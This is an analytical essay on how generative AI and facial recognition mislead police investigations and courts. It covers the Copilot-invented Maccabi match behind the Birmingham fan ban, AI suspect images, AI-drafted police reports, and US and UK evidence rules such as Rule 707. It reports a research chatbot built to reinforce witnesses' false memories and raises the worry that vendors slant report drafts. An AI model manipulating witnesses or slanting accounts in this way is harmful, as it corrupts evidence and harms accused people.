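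A print's position in the list changed examiners' decisions. They were more likely to exclude the true match or call it inconclusive when it was in a less prominent place. When they identified the wrong person, the wrong print was more likely to be near the top of the list, even when the correct one was further down. Because the lists arrived as ordinary casework, the examiners had no reason to be more careful than usual.

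The software usually ranks better candidates higher, so the ranking is informative, but an examiner who relies on it is no longer giving an independent opinion. If the examiner's conclusion matches the ranking, a court may count the two as separate pieces of evidence, even though the conclusion is partly based on the ranking.

A generative model often gives only one answer, so an investigator who sees "Mill Street" doesn't know that "Hill Street" was almost as likely.

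### The football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv with no visiting fans in the ground. The city's safety advisory group, which includes the council and the police, had recommended excluding them. West Midlands Police had pressed for the ban, and the force's evidence included a nonexistent match generated by Microsoft's Copilot.

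Guildford (2026), then the chief constable, traced the error in a letter to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee. Other official documents supply the remaining dates:

- On 5 September 2025 the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The results went by email that day to the silver commander, who was in charge of tactics.
- The silver commander noted the match in his plan.
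- On 17 September the intelligence manager mentioned it at the first meeting of the gold group, which set the strategy.
- On 16 October the advisory group recommended that no Maccabi fans attend. The prime minister and home secretary objected.
- A police document dated 23 October included the match. The advisory group considered the document the next day.

The document stated that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023. A glance at West Ham's fixtures would have shown no such match.

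The advisory group's chair asked for a "wholly fresh consideration of the issue" on 24 October. The home secretary later told Parliament that the police intelligence "hardened" at that point and the group upheld the ban (Parallel Parliament transcript, 2026).

There were several chances to catch the error. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, found that some of the document's contents had never passed through the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare it. Cooke was then chief inspector of constabulary, the official who inspects police forces in England and Wales. The UK Football Policing Unit reviewed the force's intelligence in a report dated 21 October, but the match still appeared in the document two days later. The most senior level of the force approved the document,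 and the advisory group accepted it.

Even the origin of the error was hard to establish. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) recounts that Guildford told MPs on 1 December that the match came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He learned about Copilot three days later. The committee accepted that he had not deliberately misled it, but criticised his lack of curiosity, because MPs had asked him about AI in December.

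It is much less clear that the invented match caused the ban. The advisory group first recommended the ban on 16 October, and the match was not in that day's police briefing. Cooke thought the inaccuracies would still have been in the commanders' minds. But the sentence about West Ham doesn't mention any disorder, so it gave no direct reason to exclude anyone. The case is strong evidence that a fabricated detail can get past many people, but we can infer little from it about how much the detail changed anyone's decision.

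### The wider confirmation bias

Cooke based his finding of confirmation bias mainly on how the force described Maccabi's visit to Amsterdam in November 2024, when there was violence around a match against Ajax. He compared the 24 October document with official Dutch reports and with what Dutch police told his inspectors.

| Claim in the police document | What the Dutch evidence supports |
|---|---|
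| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers. | They deployed 1,200. |
| Fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers. | There was one report of an assault on one driver. |
| Fans threw members of the public into the river. | Someone threw one Maccabi fan into a canal. The culprits were apparently pro-Palestinian. |
| Several police officers were injured. | One officer suffered hearing loss. |

All these errors made the disorder, or the fans' part in it, seem worse. We would expect careless mistakes to go in both directions, so the pattern is good evidence of bias. Cooke did not dispute that serious disorder had occurred, and he found no evidence that antisemitism had influenced the force's recommendation.

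People could make such errors without AI. The Dutch commanders said they had mentioned 5,000 officers when talking about a different match, in Paris. Guildford later called the Amsterdam figure a "professional assumption".

The force had also limited its chances of hearing contrary evidence. It consulted Dutch police but apparently not the police in places where Maccabi had played more recently, and it consulted Birmingham's Jewish community only after recommending the ban. An officer wrote up his notes of the meeting with the Dutch police as an email and then threw the originals away, so nobody can now check the email against them.

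The AI errors and the confirmation bias were partly connected, however. Cooke attributed only the West Ham match to Copilot, but the Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and found that some of this material was in a letter the police sent to the advisory group on 10 October. If that evidence is right, Copilot supplied claims that suited what the force already believed, which gave officers less reason to question them.

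The police watchdog for England and Wales, the IOPC, announced in August 2026 that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three other officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation does not mean any of them will face disciplinary proceedings.

### Generated faces and false memories

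Investigators can look up a false fixture, but an invented face can change the memory they would use to check it. In 2025 the Washington Post reported that police in Goodyear, Arizona, were using ChatGPT to make realistic pictures of suspects. The department's artist interviewed a witness, drew a sketch by hand and had ChatGPT turn it into something like a photograph. He expected the public to pay more attention to this image than to a pencil drawing.

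A realistic picture of a suspect may attract attention, but it can also mislead people. They know to allow for error in a pencil sketch because it looks approximate. A realistic picture has pores, a hairline and a particular shape of ear, most of which the witness never described. Someone may report the wrong man because his ear matches, or not report the culprit because his doesn't. The artist can ask the witness to correct the picture, but by then the witness has spent time looking at a detailed face that isn't the culprit's.

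Researchers disagree about whether making a likeness harms a witness's memory. In *Building Face Composites Can Harm Lineup Identification Performance* (2005), Wells, Charman and Olson found that people who built a face from a menu of features were later less likely to pick out the real face. A later meta-analysis by Tredoux and colleagues found no consistent harm. Neither study tested faces as realistic as those ChatGPT generates.

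AI-altered pictures are another reason for concern. For *Synthetic Human Memories* (2025), Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a set of photographs, and later showed them either the same photographs again or versions that AI had edited, animated or both. The participants then answered questions about the originals. Those who saw videos made from edited photographs reported about twice as many false memories as those who saw the originals again, and were more confident in them.

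A chatbot can have a similar effect through its questions. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 200 people watch a video of an armed robbery and then answer 25 questions, five of which were misleading. One was about a security camera where the robbers had parked, although they had arrived on foot. Some participants answered a written survey, and others talked to a chatbot that confirmed and elaborated on their wrong answers. The chatbot produced 1.7 times as many false memories as the survey and more than three times as many as a control condition without the misleading interview. The number of false memories it produced had not fallen a week later.

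The researchers designed that chatbot to mislead, so the results show what a misleading interviewer can do but not how often an ordinary one does it. The participants also watched a short video rather than experiencing a crime. Still, a witness who agrees with a generated picture after studying it has not independently confirmed it.

### AI drafts of police reports

Police officers are witnesses too, and some now read a model's account of an incident before they write their own. Products such as Axon's Draft One turn body camera audio into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) found that a small but growing number of departments in the state were using such tools.

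The best-known error came from a trial of AI-drafted police reports in Heber City, Utah. *The Princess and the Frog* was playing on a television during a police call, and the resulting draft said the officer had turned into a frog. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) points out that this was a very safe mistake, because nobody would sign such a report. The blog contrasts it with a draft that says a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he reached "toward" it. The wrong word could help justify a shooting, and a tired officer could easily miss it.

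Prosecutors have already seen more plausible errors. In 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police it would not accept reports written with AI. It cited an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

The usual safeguard is the officer's review of the draft. Fradella and White (2026) conclude in *AI is writing police reports* that the tools do not save time and can introduce errors even when officers review the drafts. If the tools did save time, a department could spend it on more careful checks.

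Reviewing a draft also requires less recall than writing one. An officer who reads that a suspect reached "into" his waistband can accept the word because it is plausible, without remembering whether the suspect reached toward the waistband or into it. The false-memory experiments suggest that reading the draft could change what the officer later says in court, although they did not test police officers. A department could test this by staging incidents, showing officers drafts with planted errors, having half of them write their recollections first, and counting how many of the errors each group later repeats under questioning.

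Some distortions could be deliberate. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, warns that a company selling both report-writing software and other police technology has an interest in how reports describe its products. His argument doesn't depend on any company having acted on that interest. But if one did, an officer would be unlikely to notice an omission that made a draft read more smoothly.

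### The defence that an output is only a lead

Police often answer such worries by saying that they use an output only as an investigative lead. This defence is reasonable in principle, because police already act on anonymous tips that are often wrong, and sending a car to the wrong street does little harm. But the defence depends on officers finding independent evidence before they do anything more serious.

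Police use of facial recognition has tested this defence for years. The software searches a database for faces like the one in an image. Like a generative model, it gives police a plausible answer that may be wrong, although it doesn't generate anything. Many departments tell officers to treat the result only as a lead.

Robert Williams's case shows how a lead can become an arrest. Detroit police wanted to identify a man who had stolen watches from a shop. A search using a frame from the shop's video returned 243 photographs, and an old driving-licence picture of Williams was ninth. The person who ran the search judged Williams the best match. A detective then put his picture in a six-photograph line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had seen the thief only on the video. She picked Williams. In January 2020 police arrested him in front of his family and held him for about 30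 hours.

The line-up mostly repeated the search, although it looked like independent evidence. The software had picked out people who resembled the thief, so a witness was likely to see the resemblance too. Suppose a witness picks the thief 60 percent of the time when he is in the line-up, and picks an ordinary innocent suspect 5 percent of the time. Her choice then has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.05, or 12. If software selected the innocent suspect because he closely resembles the thief, she might pick him 40 percent of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.5. For a suspect who was as likely as not to be guilty beforehand, a ratio of 12 raises the probability of guilt to 92 percent, while a ratio of 1.5 raises it only to 60 percent.

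In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a facial recognition match and a photographic line-up. She was eight months pregnant, and the woman in the video was not visibly pregnant. That obvious difference should have ended the inquiry into her, but police gave more weight to the match and the line-up, which both seemed to confirm that she was the suspect. Prosecutors dropped the case a month later.

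The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that American police had wrongfully arrested at least eight people after facial recognition matches. It also found 15 departments that had arrested people identified this way without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. These counts don't give an error rate, but they show that officers sometimes arrest people without first corroborating the match. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based on a match alone or a match followed directly by a line-up.

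### Looking at the evidence first

The most direct way to prevent anchoring is to have the investigator make a judgment before she sees the model's answer. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) sets out such a procedure for forensic laboratories, called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner analyses the crime-scene evidence and records the result before seeing the suspect's sample. She may revise her analysis afterwards, but only within limits, and she must record each change.

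For the muffled call, the procedure would work like this:

1. The investigator listens to the recording and writes down what she hears, including "cannot tell" where that is the truth.
2. She notes how sure she is of each important word.
3. She opens the model's transcript and marks where it differs from her notes.
4. She replays those passages. If she changes her mind, she keeps the original note and writes down why.
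5. Only then does she look at other information, such as a suspect's address.

If she wrote "cannot tell" and the transcript says "Mill Street", the record shows that the name came from the model.

There is good evidence that examiners' observations change once they see the suspect's sample. For *Changes in Latent Fingerprint Examiners' Markup Between Analysis and Comparison*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2015) had 170 examiners mark the features they saw in a latent print before and after seeing the known print. The examiners added or removed features in 90 percent of identifications. In the study's one false identification, the examiner had added almost all of the matching features after seeing the known print. Most such changes are not mistakes, since a clear print can draw attention to a real detail in a blurred one. A record of the marks made before and after the comparison lets a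 reviewer tell whether a conclusion rests on the original observations or on later additions.

The same order helps people who work with AI. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the design made them think first, for example by asking for their decision before showing the AI's suggestion. They liked those designs least, so many officers would probably switch the step off if their police force let them.

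Writing down a theory too early can also bias an investigator. In *Prime Suspect* (2009), O'Brien gave people a mock police file and asked some of them to name a suspect halfway through. They then interpreted the evidence as more consistent with that suspect's guilt than people who had not named anyone did. Asking people why their theory might be wrong reduced the bias. An investigator should therefore record what she can hear before she records any theory of the crime.

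The procedure's main drawback is the time it takes. A force with 1,000 hours of recordings cannot have someone listen to all of them before opening the transcripts, since it bought the tool to avoid that work. The force can instead let the model find relevant passages and give the investigator only the timestamp of each one, without the transcript. She would then need to listen to perhaps a minute of audio before making an arrest or applying for a warrant.

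### When examiners need context

Forensic examiners object that they cannot work without context, and some context is clearly necessary. A fingerprint examiner should know whether a print came from a curved bottle or a flat window, because the surface affects the print's shape. Someone transcribing a call needs to know which language to expect.

The harder cases involve information that is both useful and biasing. In *Cognitive Bias in Forensic Pathology Decisions*, Dror and colleagues (2021) gave 133 pathologists the same medical findings about a dead child. The pathologists were more likely to call the death a homicide if told that the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if told that the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. Many pathologists objected that a death investigation can legitimately consider who was looking after the child. They also pointed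 out that the study changed race and carer together, so nobody can tell which one affected the decisions.

They have good reason to object to withholding all context, but sequential unmasking does not require that. The pathologist can record a conclusion based on the body alone, then read about the carer and record whether the conclusion has changed. A court would then know how much of the opinion was medical. The procedure works less well when the pathologist needs context to decide what to examine, such as which tests to order. A second person can help by passing on only the information needed at each stage, though a small office may not have anyone to spare.

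Christophe Champod, a fingerprint researcher, worried in *Research Focused Mainly on Bias Will Paralyse Forensic Science* (2014) that attention to bias would crowd out work on how much the evidence itself is worth. An unbiased examiner using an invalid method is still unreliable, and bite-mark comparison would have been invalid whatever order examiners worked in. But reducing bias doesn't conflict with validating methods, and recording an observation first takes little effort compared with a validation study.

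Some objections come from overconfidence. Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2017) surveyed 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries for *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*. Many thought bias affected other examiners but not themselves, and most believed they were immune or could overcome it by willpower. Fewer than half supported blind testing. The five examiners in the Mayfield experiment had been told to ignore the context.

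### Showing alternatives and marking generated details

Software can make a single answer less persuasive by showing alternatives. For the muffled call, it could list "Mill Street", "Hill Street" and "inaudible" in random order, without scores, and let the investigator choose after listening. Random order removes the hint that fingerprint examiners took from a candidate's place at the top of the list. It also slows the work, because the best candidate is no longer always listed first.

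People often make mistakes when choosing a face from a list of possible matches. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, showed participants a photograph with a list of similar faces that software had found in a passport database. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist examiners did better than both groups by 20 percentage points. Every list should therefore include "none of these", and the choice should go to someone whose accuracy the force has measured.

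Marking the doubtful parts of an output can direct attention to them, provided the software marks the right parts. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos and colleagues studied 30 programmers who were using AI to write code. The programmers worked faster and made better-targeted edits when the tool highlighted code that a separate model predicted they would change, but highlighting code to which the generating model had given a low probability did not help them. Likewise, a transcript that underlines only the words its model gave a low probability may leave a common but wrong street name unmarked.

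Marking where a detail came from is safer than marking how likely it is. Each name in a case summary could link to the time in the recording or the page in the file where it appears, and a name without a link would stand out. An enhanced face has no boundary between recorded and invented detail, so the original frame should always appear beside it.

A label should also stay with the text when it is copied. The chief constable did not know that the West Ham match came from Copilot, partly because it had passed through an email, a plan and a meeting before it reached the final document. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that the inspectorate now wants members of safety advisory groups to declare where they have used AI. A note beside the sentence about the match would be more useful than a general declaration on the first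 page.

### A second person who works blind

A second reviewer adds little if she knows what the first one concluded. In *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2011), Dror and Hampikian studied a DNA mixture from a rape case in Georgia. The original analysts knew that another defendant had accused the suspect, and concluded that he could not be excluded as a contributor. The researchers gave the same data to 17 analysts who didn't have that information. One agreed, four called it inconclusive and 12 excluded him. The experiment doesn't prove who was right, and the laboratories may have had different rules. But the original conclusion would have looked much less secure if even two of the 17 had reviewed the data at the time.

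The fingerprint studies support the same conclusion, since no two examiners made the same false identification when they worked separately. In the Mayfield case, four examiners who had not worked separately all made the same false identification.

When AI is involved, the second reviewer has to form her judgment without seeing the model's output or the first reviewer's opinion. If she reads the output first, she may find the same false details plausible and catch few that the first reviewer missed.

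Blind review roughly doubles the work on the material it covers. A force can limit it to the few details on which an arrest, a warrant or a public warning depends, plus a random sample of other cases to measure how often the two reviewers disagree. Small forces could review short recordings for each other, which would also make it easier to keep the reviewer from hearing about the case.

### Keeping the first draft and withdrawing false details

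An officer's edits are evidence of how carefully he reviewed a draft, but nobody can identify them unless the original draft is saved. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Axon had designed Draft One not to save its original drafts. If a signed report contains the phrase "into his waistband", nobody can establish whether the officer or the software chose it. With the original drafts, a department could also count the errors that officers catch and compare them with the errors that later emerge from the video.

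Drafts cost almost nothing to store. The main drawback of keeping them is that prosecutors may have to disclose them, and defence lawyers will use every correction to attack the officer. Some of those attacks will be unfair, because a corrected draft shows that the review worked. However, deleting the drafts protects careless officers as well as careful ones.

Removing a false detail from the latest document is not enough. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that a cupboard had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said it had been empty. Readers who remembered the correction still used the paint to explain the smoke. They relied on it less when the messages gave another cause for the fire. A correction should therefore replace the false detail with the true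 one where possible.

The force also needs to find everything based on the false detail. That is practical only if each document records its sources, so that a search for the Copilot result of 5 September would find the email, the silver commander's plan, the notes of the gold meeting and the document of 23 October. The person responsible should then tell everyone who received these documents, and someone who never saw the false detail should reconsider any decision that relied on it.

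In Birmingham, tracing the false claims would have led beyond the advisory group. One officer told Cooke's inspectors that the force took its main media messages from the silver commander's document. Correcting only that document would not have corrected its false claims about the fans in interviews the public had already heard.

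## Who requires validation, and at what stage

The transcript containing "Mill Street" may be used at several stages of a case. An officer sends a car there, a judge signs a search warrant, a prosecutor files charges, and the defendant pleads guilty or goes to trial. In the United States, the trial is usually the only stage at which anyone has to prove that the transcription tool works, and there are exceptions even then.

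| Stage | Who decides | What US law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Following a lead | A police officer | No evidence that the tool is accurate |
| Search or arrest warrant | A judge, who usually hears only from the police | A fair probability, with no set error rate |
| Charge | A prosecutor, sometimes with a grand jury | Probable cause, with no separate test of the tool |
| Guilty plea | The defendant | Some factual basis for the plea |
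| Trial | A judge, before the jury sees the evidence | Proof of reliability, if an expert presents the output |

### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

American courts use two main tests for scientific evidence. The older one comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which an appeals court refused to admit a lie-detector test based on blood pressure. Under *Frye*, a technique must be generally accepted by specialists in its field. Several states, including Washington and New York, still use this test.

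The Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in the federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). A judge now considers whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely specialists accept it. None of these factors is decisive. In 1999 the court extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on experience.

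Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets four requirements for expert testimony. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, the methods must be reliable, and the expert must have applied them reliably to the case. The last two roughly match PCAST's foundational validity and validity as applied.

Since December 2023 the rule has also stated that the party offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not meets all four requirements. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had been leaving these requirements for the jury to weigh. Under the official note to the 2023 amendment, judges should, where possible, get an estimate of a forensic method's error rate. The "more likely than not" standard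 sets how sure the judge must be that a method is reliable, but it does not set a maximum error rate.

Courts have admitted unreliable methods under both tests. Forensic dentists accepted bite-mark comparison for decades, so it could pass Frye, and federal judges rarely excluded the prosecution's experts even after Daubert required them to consider error rates.

### The Puloka ruling

In March 2024, a Washington trial court applied the Frye standard to exclude an AI-enhanced video in *State v. Puloka*. The defendant was charged with murdering three people and claimed self-defence. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone, but the footage was blurred. The defence wanted to show the jury a version sharpened with Topaz Video AI.

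The defence's expert was a videographer and film-maker. According to Casebriefsco's *State v. Puloka*, he acknowledged having no forensic training. He did not know what videos the developer had used to train the software or whether it used generative AI. The prosecution called a certified forensic video analyst, who had testified about equally often for each side over the previous ten years. The analyst said the software had multiplied the number of pixels by about 16, changed the shapes and colours of objects, and removed information that an analyst would need.

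Any program that enlarges a picture 16 times, including those that forensic analysts accept, adds 15 new pixels for each recorded one, so the number of added pixels alone doesn't count much against Topaz. One accepted method, nearest neighbour, copies the closest recorded pixel, and another analyst who runs it will get the same picture. Topaz instead added pixels that its training made likely, by a process that nobody in the courtroom could explain or repeat.

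Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, notes that the court treated the technique as novel, so the defence had to show that specialists accepted it. The judge held that the relevant specialists were forensic video analysts, who had not accepted the technique, even though film-makers use such tools all the time. According to the order, which Resch quotes in *When AI Invents the Pixels*, the enhanced video "does not show with integrity what actually happened". The judge also thought that the video could confuse the jury and lead to a "trial within a trial" about the software.

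The defence lost little evidence when the court excluded the enhanced version, because the jury could still watch the original and another defence expert could work from it. The jury convicted Puloka, and he received life without parole.

The defence had offered no validation tests, so the court did not have to decide what test result would be sufficient. The court also relied heavily on the forensic community's caution. If forensic analysts adopted an untested enhancer, Frye alone would give a judge little reason to exclude it.

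### Later rulings

As of December 2025, Resch knew of no published American decision approving generative enhancement of video. Puloka is only a trial-court ruling, so other courts do not have to follow it.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a family trust, a New York judge held that lawyers must disclose evidence generated by AI and that the court should hold a Frye hearing before admitting it. An expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his estimate of the damages, but he couldn't recall what he had typed or explain how Copilot worked. The judge put a simple investment question to Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different answers, ranging from about $948,000 to a little over $951,000, though a calculation should give the same answer each time.

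CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a witness in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who had used ChatGPT to help create his report. In a sense, the system worked as it should, because the other side could question him about it in front of the jury.

Courts have also had to assess recordings that a party presents as real. In 2025 a California judge threw out a civil case, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake of a witness. Parties can also falsely claim that real evidence is fake. Kyla Lee's *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026) describes an Ontario case in which the court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

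### Output without an expert

An expert who relies on AI must satisfy Rule 702. It is much less clear what happens when no expert testifies. Furman gives the example of a facial recognition result presented by someone who "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. An officer could likewise read out the transcript of the muffled call and, under cross-examination, say only that the software had produced it.

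The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules tried to fill this gap with a new Rule 707. It voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. The draft, published that August, would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if a human witness would have had to meet them to give the same conclusion. It exempted simple scientific instruments.

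The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reports that it held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. In May 2026 it redrafted the rule but decided not to publish the redraft for comment. The redraft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated. It would require reasonable notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

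The note to the redraft comes closer to a validation standard than anything else in American evidence law. It lists what judges should consider: whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case, whether independent evaluators have tested it, what records it keeps, and whether someone else could reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. The party offering it can avoid exclusion by having an expert explain how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. PCAST relies on black-box studies by the same reasoning.

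Still, the redraft might miss some of the outputs that matter most. It uses the wording of a 2020 law, which defines AI as a system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions". A lawyer could argue that a sharpened image of a face is none of these. The committee's separate draft rule on deepfakes covers systems that create images, audio and text, so the drafters could borrow that wording.

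Rule 707 would apply only where a human witness would need expertise to reach the same conclusion as the model. Anyone can write down clear speech, so a court might not apply the rule to ordinary transcripts. But listeners who disagree about a muffled word may need an expert, in which case the rule could apply.

### The argument over Rule 707

Supporters of the rule, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Critics feared that a rule for such evidence would encourage more of it. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this". Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* describes her suggestions as especially influential. She proposed the term "computer-generated conclusions",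 which would also cover software that follows fixed rules. That seems wise, because two DNA-mixture programs can disagree whether or not they are classified as AI.

The rule drew an unusual mix of opponents. Above the Law, a legal news site, reported that both class-action lawyers and companies' in-house lawyers objected at the January hearing, and called the rule an answer to "a problem that's not a problem". The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the wording would probably let in more unreliable evidence. The criminal defence lawyers' association, NACDL (2026), supported the committee's interest in the subject but asked it to pause. According to Lexvisio (2026), other critics called the draft too broad or expected it to cause too many side disputes.

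The existing rules offer some protection. Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that need specialised knowledge, and a judge can exclude misleading evidence under Rule 403. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a system's output by showing that the system "produces an accurate result". But this is a low bar, because the party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that the output is authentic. An authentic output can also be wrong, as when a genuine printout from a transcription tool gives the wrong street. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the complaint that the rule confuses authenticity with reliability.

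According to Furman, a few critics told the committee that the rule was premature because there was no problem to address yet, and that it should wait to see how AI develops. But a lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that the problem is rare, since trial judges admit a great deal of evidence without writing an opinion. One witness in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) wanted the committee to write standards for machines instead of borrowing vocabulary designed for human experts, and thought getting the rule right was worth the extra time.

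Some commentators would always require an expert, so that the parties have someone to cross-examine. Others replied that good validation tests could be enough. An expert who doesn't know a tool's error rate adds very little, as the videographer in Puloka showed. But test results usually need explaining, and someone has to tell the court whether the recordings in the test were as noisy as the one in the case. The redraft's presumption in favour of an expert seems a sensible compromise, as long as courts don't accept an expert in place of the tests.

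Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would use the hearsay rule instead. That rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them outside court to prove that it is true. Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. He would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, which would exclude them unless an exception applied. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) gives his summary of the argument. Furman's committee thought the existing hearsay rule probably did not cover AI, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

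Bellin's approach would resolve the case of the officer and ChatGPT without a long hearing about the software. The hearsay exceptions pose a harder problem. Courts admit an excited utterance because a shocked person has had little time to make something up, which is no reason to trust a model. They also admit an organisation's routine records unless the opponent shows that the records are untrustworthy. A police force that used an AI tool to transcribe every call might claim that exception, and the defendant would then have to prove that the tool was unreliable. Bellin considers the hearsay framework well suited to sorting good AI evidence from bad, but it could do so only if judges asked for error rates when applying the exceptions.

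### The October 2026 meeting

Neither Rule 707 nor the draft deepfake rule, 901(c), is in force. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years away. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from LCJ, a group that comments on court rules, described the symposium planned for October as a chance to decide whether either rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

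The committee met in Boston on 15 October and heard from a panel on deepfakes. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that a lawyer from OpenAI did not expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in future. At present, a witness who says "that is the video I took" is usually enough to authenticate a recording. Under draft Rule 901(c), a party who called a recording fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show it was more likely than not authentic.

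The committee has not hurried because few judges have seen the problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge. Brinsa notes that this figure reflects only recordings that somebody questioned.

### Laboratories

Forensic laboratories face validation requirements earlier than courts do. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to validate any method it develops itself, adapts or uses outside its intended scope, and to keep records of the validation. Outside assessors check this before accrediting the laboratory for particular kinds of test, so accreditation for DNA analysis doesn't automatically cover an AI enhancer. ISO 21043, a newer series written for forensic science, covers the process from the crime scene through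 analysis and interpretation to the final report.

Organisations have to follow these standards only if they adopt them or if a law or contract requires it. Some American states require their crime laboratories to be accredited, but that requirement does not cover a detective who sharpens a photograph at his desk.

England and Wales have gone further. The Forensic Science Regulator has legal powers under a 2021 act, and its statutory code took effect in October 2023. The code lists forensic activities, including work on digital devices, and requires those who carry them out to use validated methods. Experts must declare whether they complied with the code. The regulator can order a provider to stop work that puts an investigation or trial at risk, even before a case reaches court. A breach of the code doesn't automatically exclude evidence, but a judge may take it into account. The code covers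 only the activities it lists, and most people would not consider it forensic science when an intelligence manager asks Copilot about a football match.

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches over shortfalls in the accounts, relying on a computer system called Horizon that turned out to be faulty. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. The presumption is particularly unhelpful for generative models, because they can work as designed and still be wrong. If a lorry drowns out part of a recording, a transcription model may write "Mill Street" because those words are likely, even if the speaker didn't say them.

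### Rules for the police

Police forces have fewer rules than laboratories do, and most police rules concern disclosure and review. In June 2026 the British police AI centre advised against drafting statements for court with generative AI. That advice would have covered the Copilot statement that the Court of Appeal criticised, but it doesn't cover a transcript that officers use only to decide where to go.

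Utah and California have passed laws on police reports written with generative AI. Since 2025, Utah has required any report written partly or wholly with generative AI to carry a notice saying so, and its author to certify that they checked it for accuracy. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires the report to name the program. The officer must sign to confirm the facts. For as long as the department keeps the report, it must also keep the first draft and a record of who used the program and which recordings were used.

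California's requirement to keep the draft is the more useful one because it lets others see what the officer changed. But neither law requires anyone to measure the software's error rate before officers start using it. An officer who signs accepts responsibility but may still have missed a mistake.

In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and stop using it if it did not meet the policy's requirements. Agencies had a year to put this in place, and an agency's own AI chief can waive the requirements. Many law-enforcement uses count as high-impact, and the policy applies to the FBI but not to the local police departments that make most American arrests.

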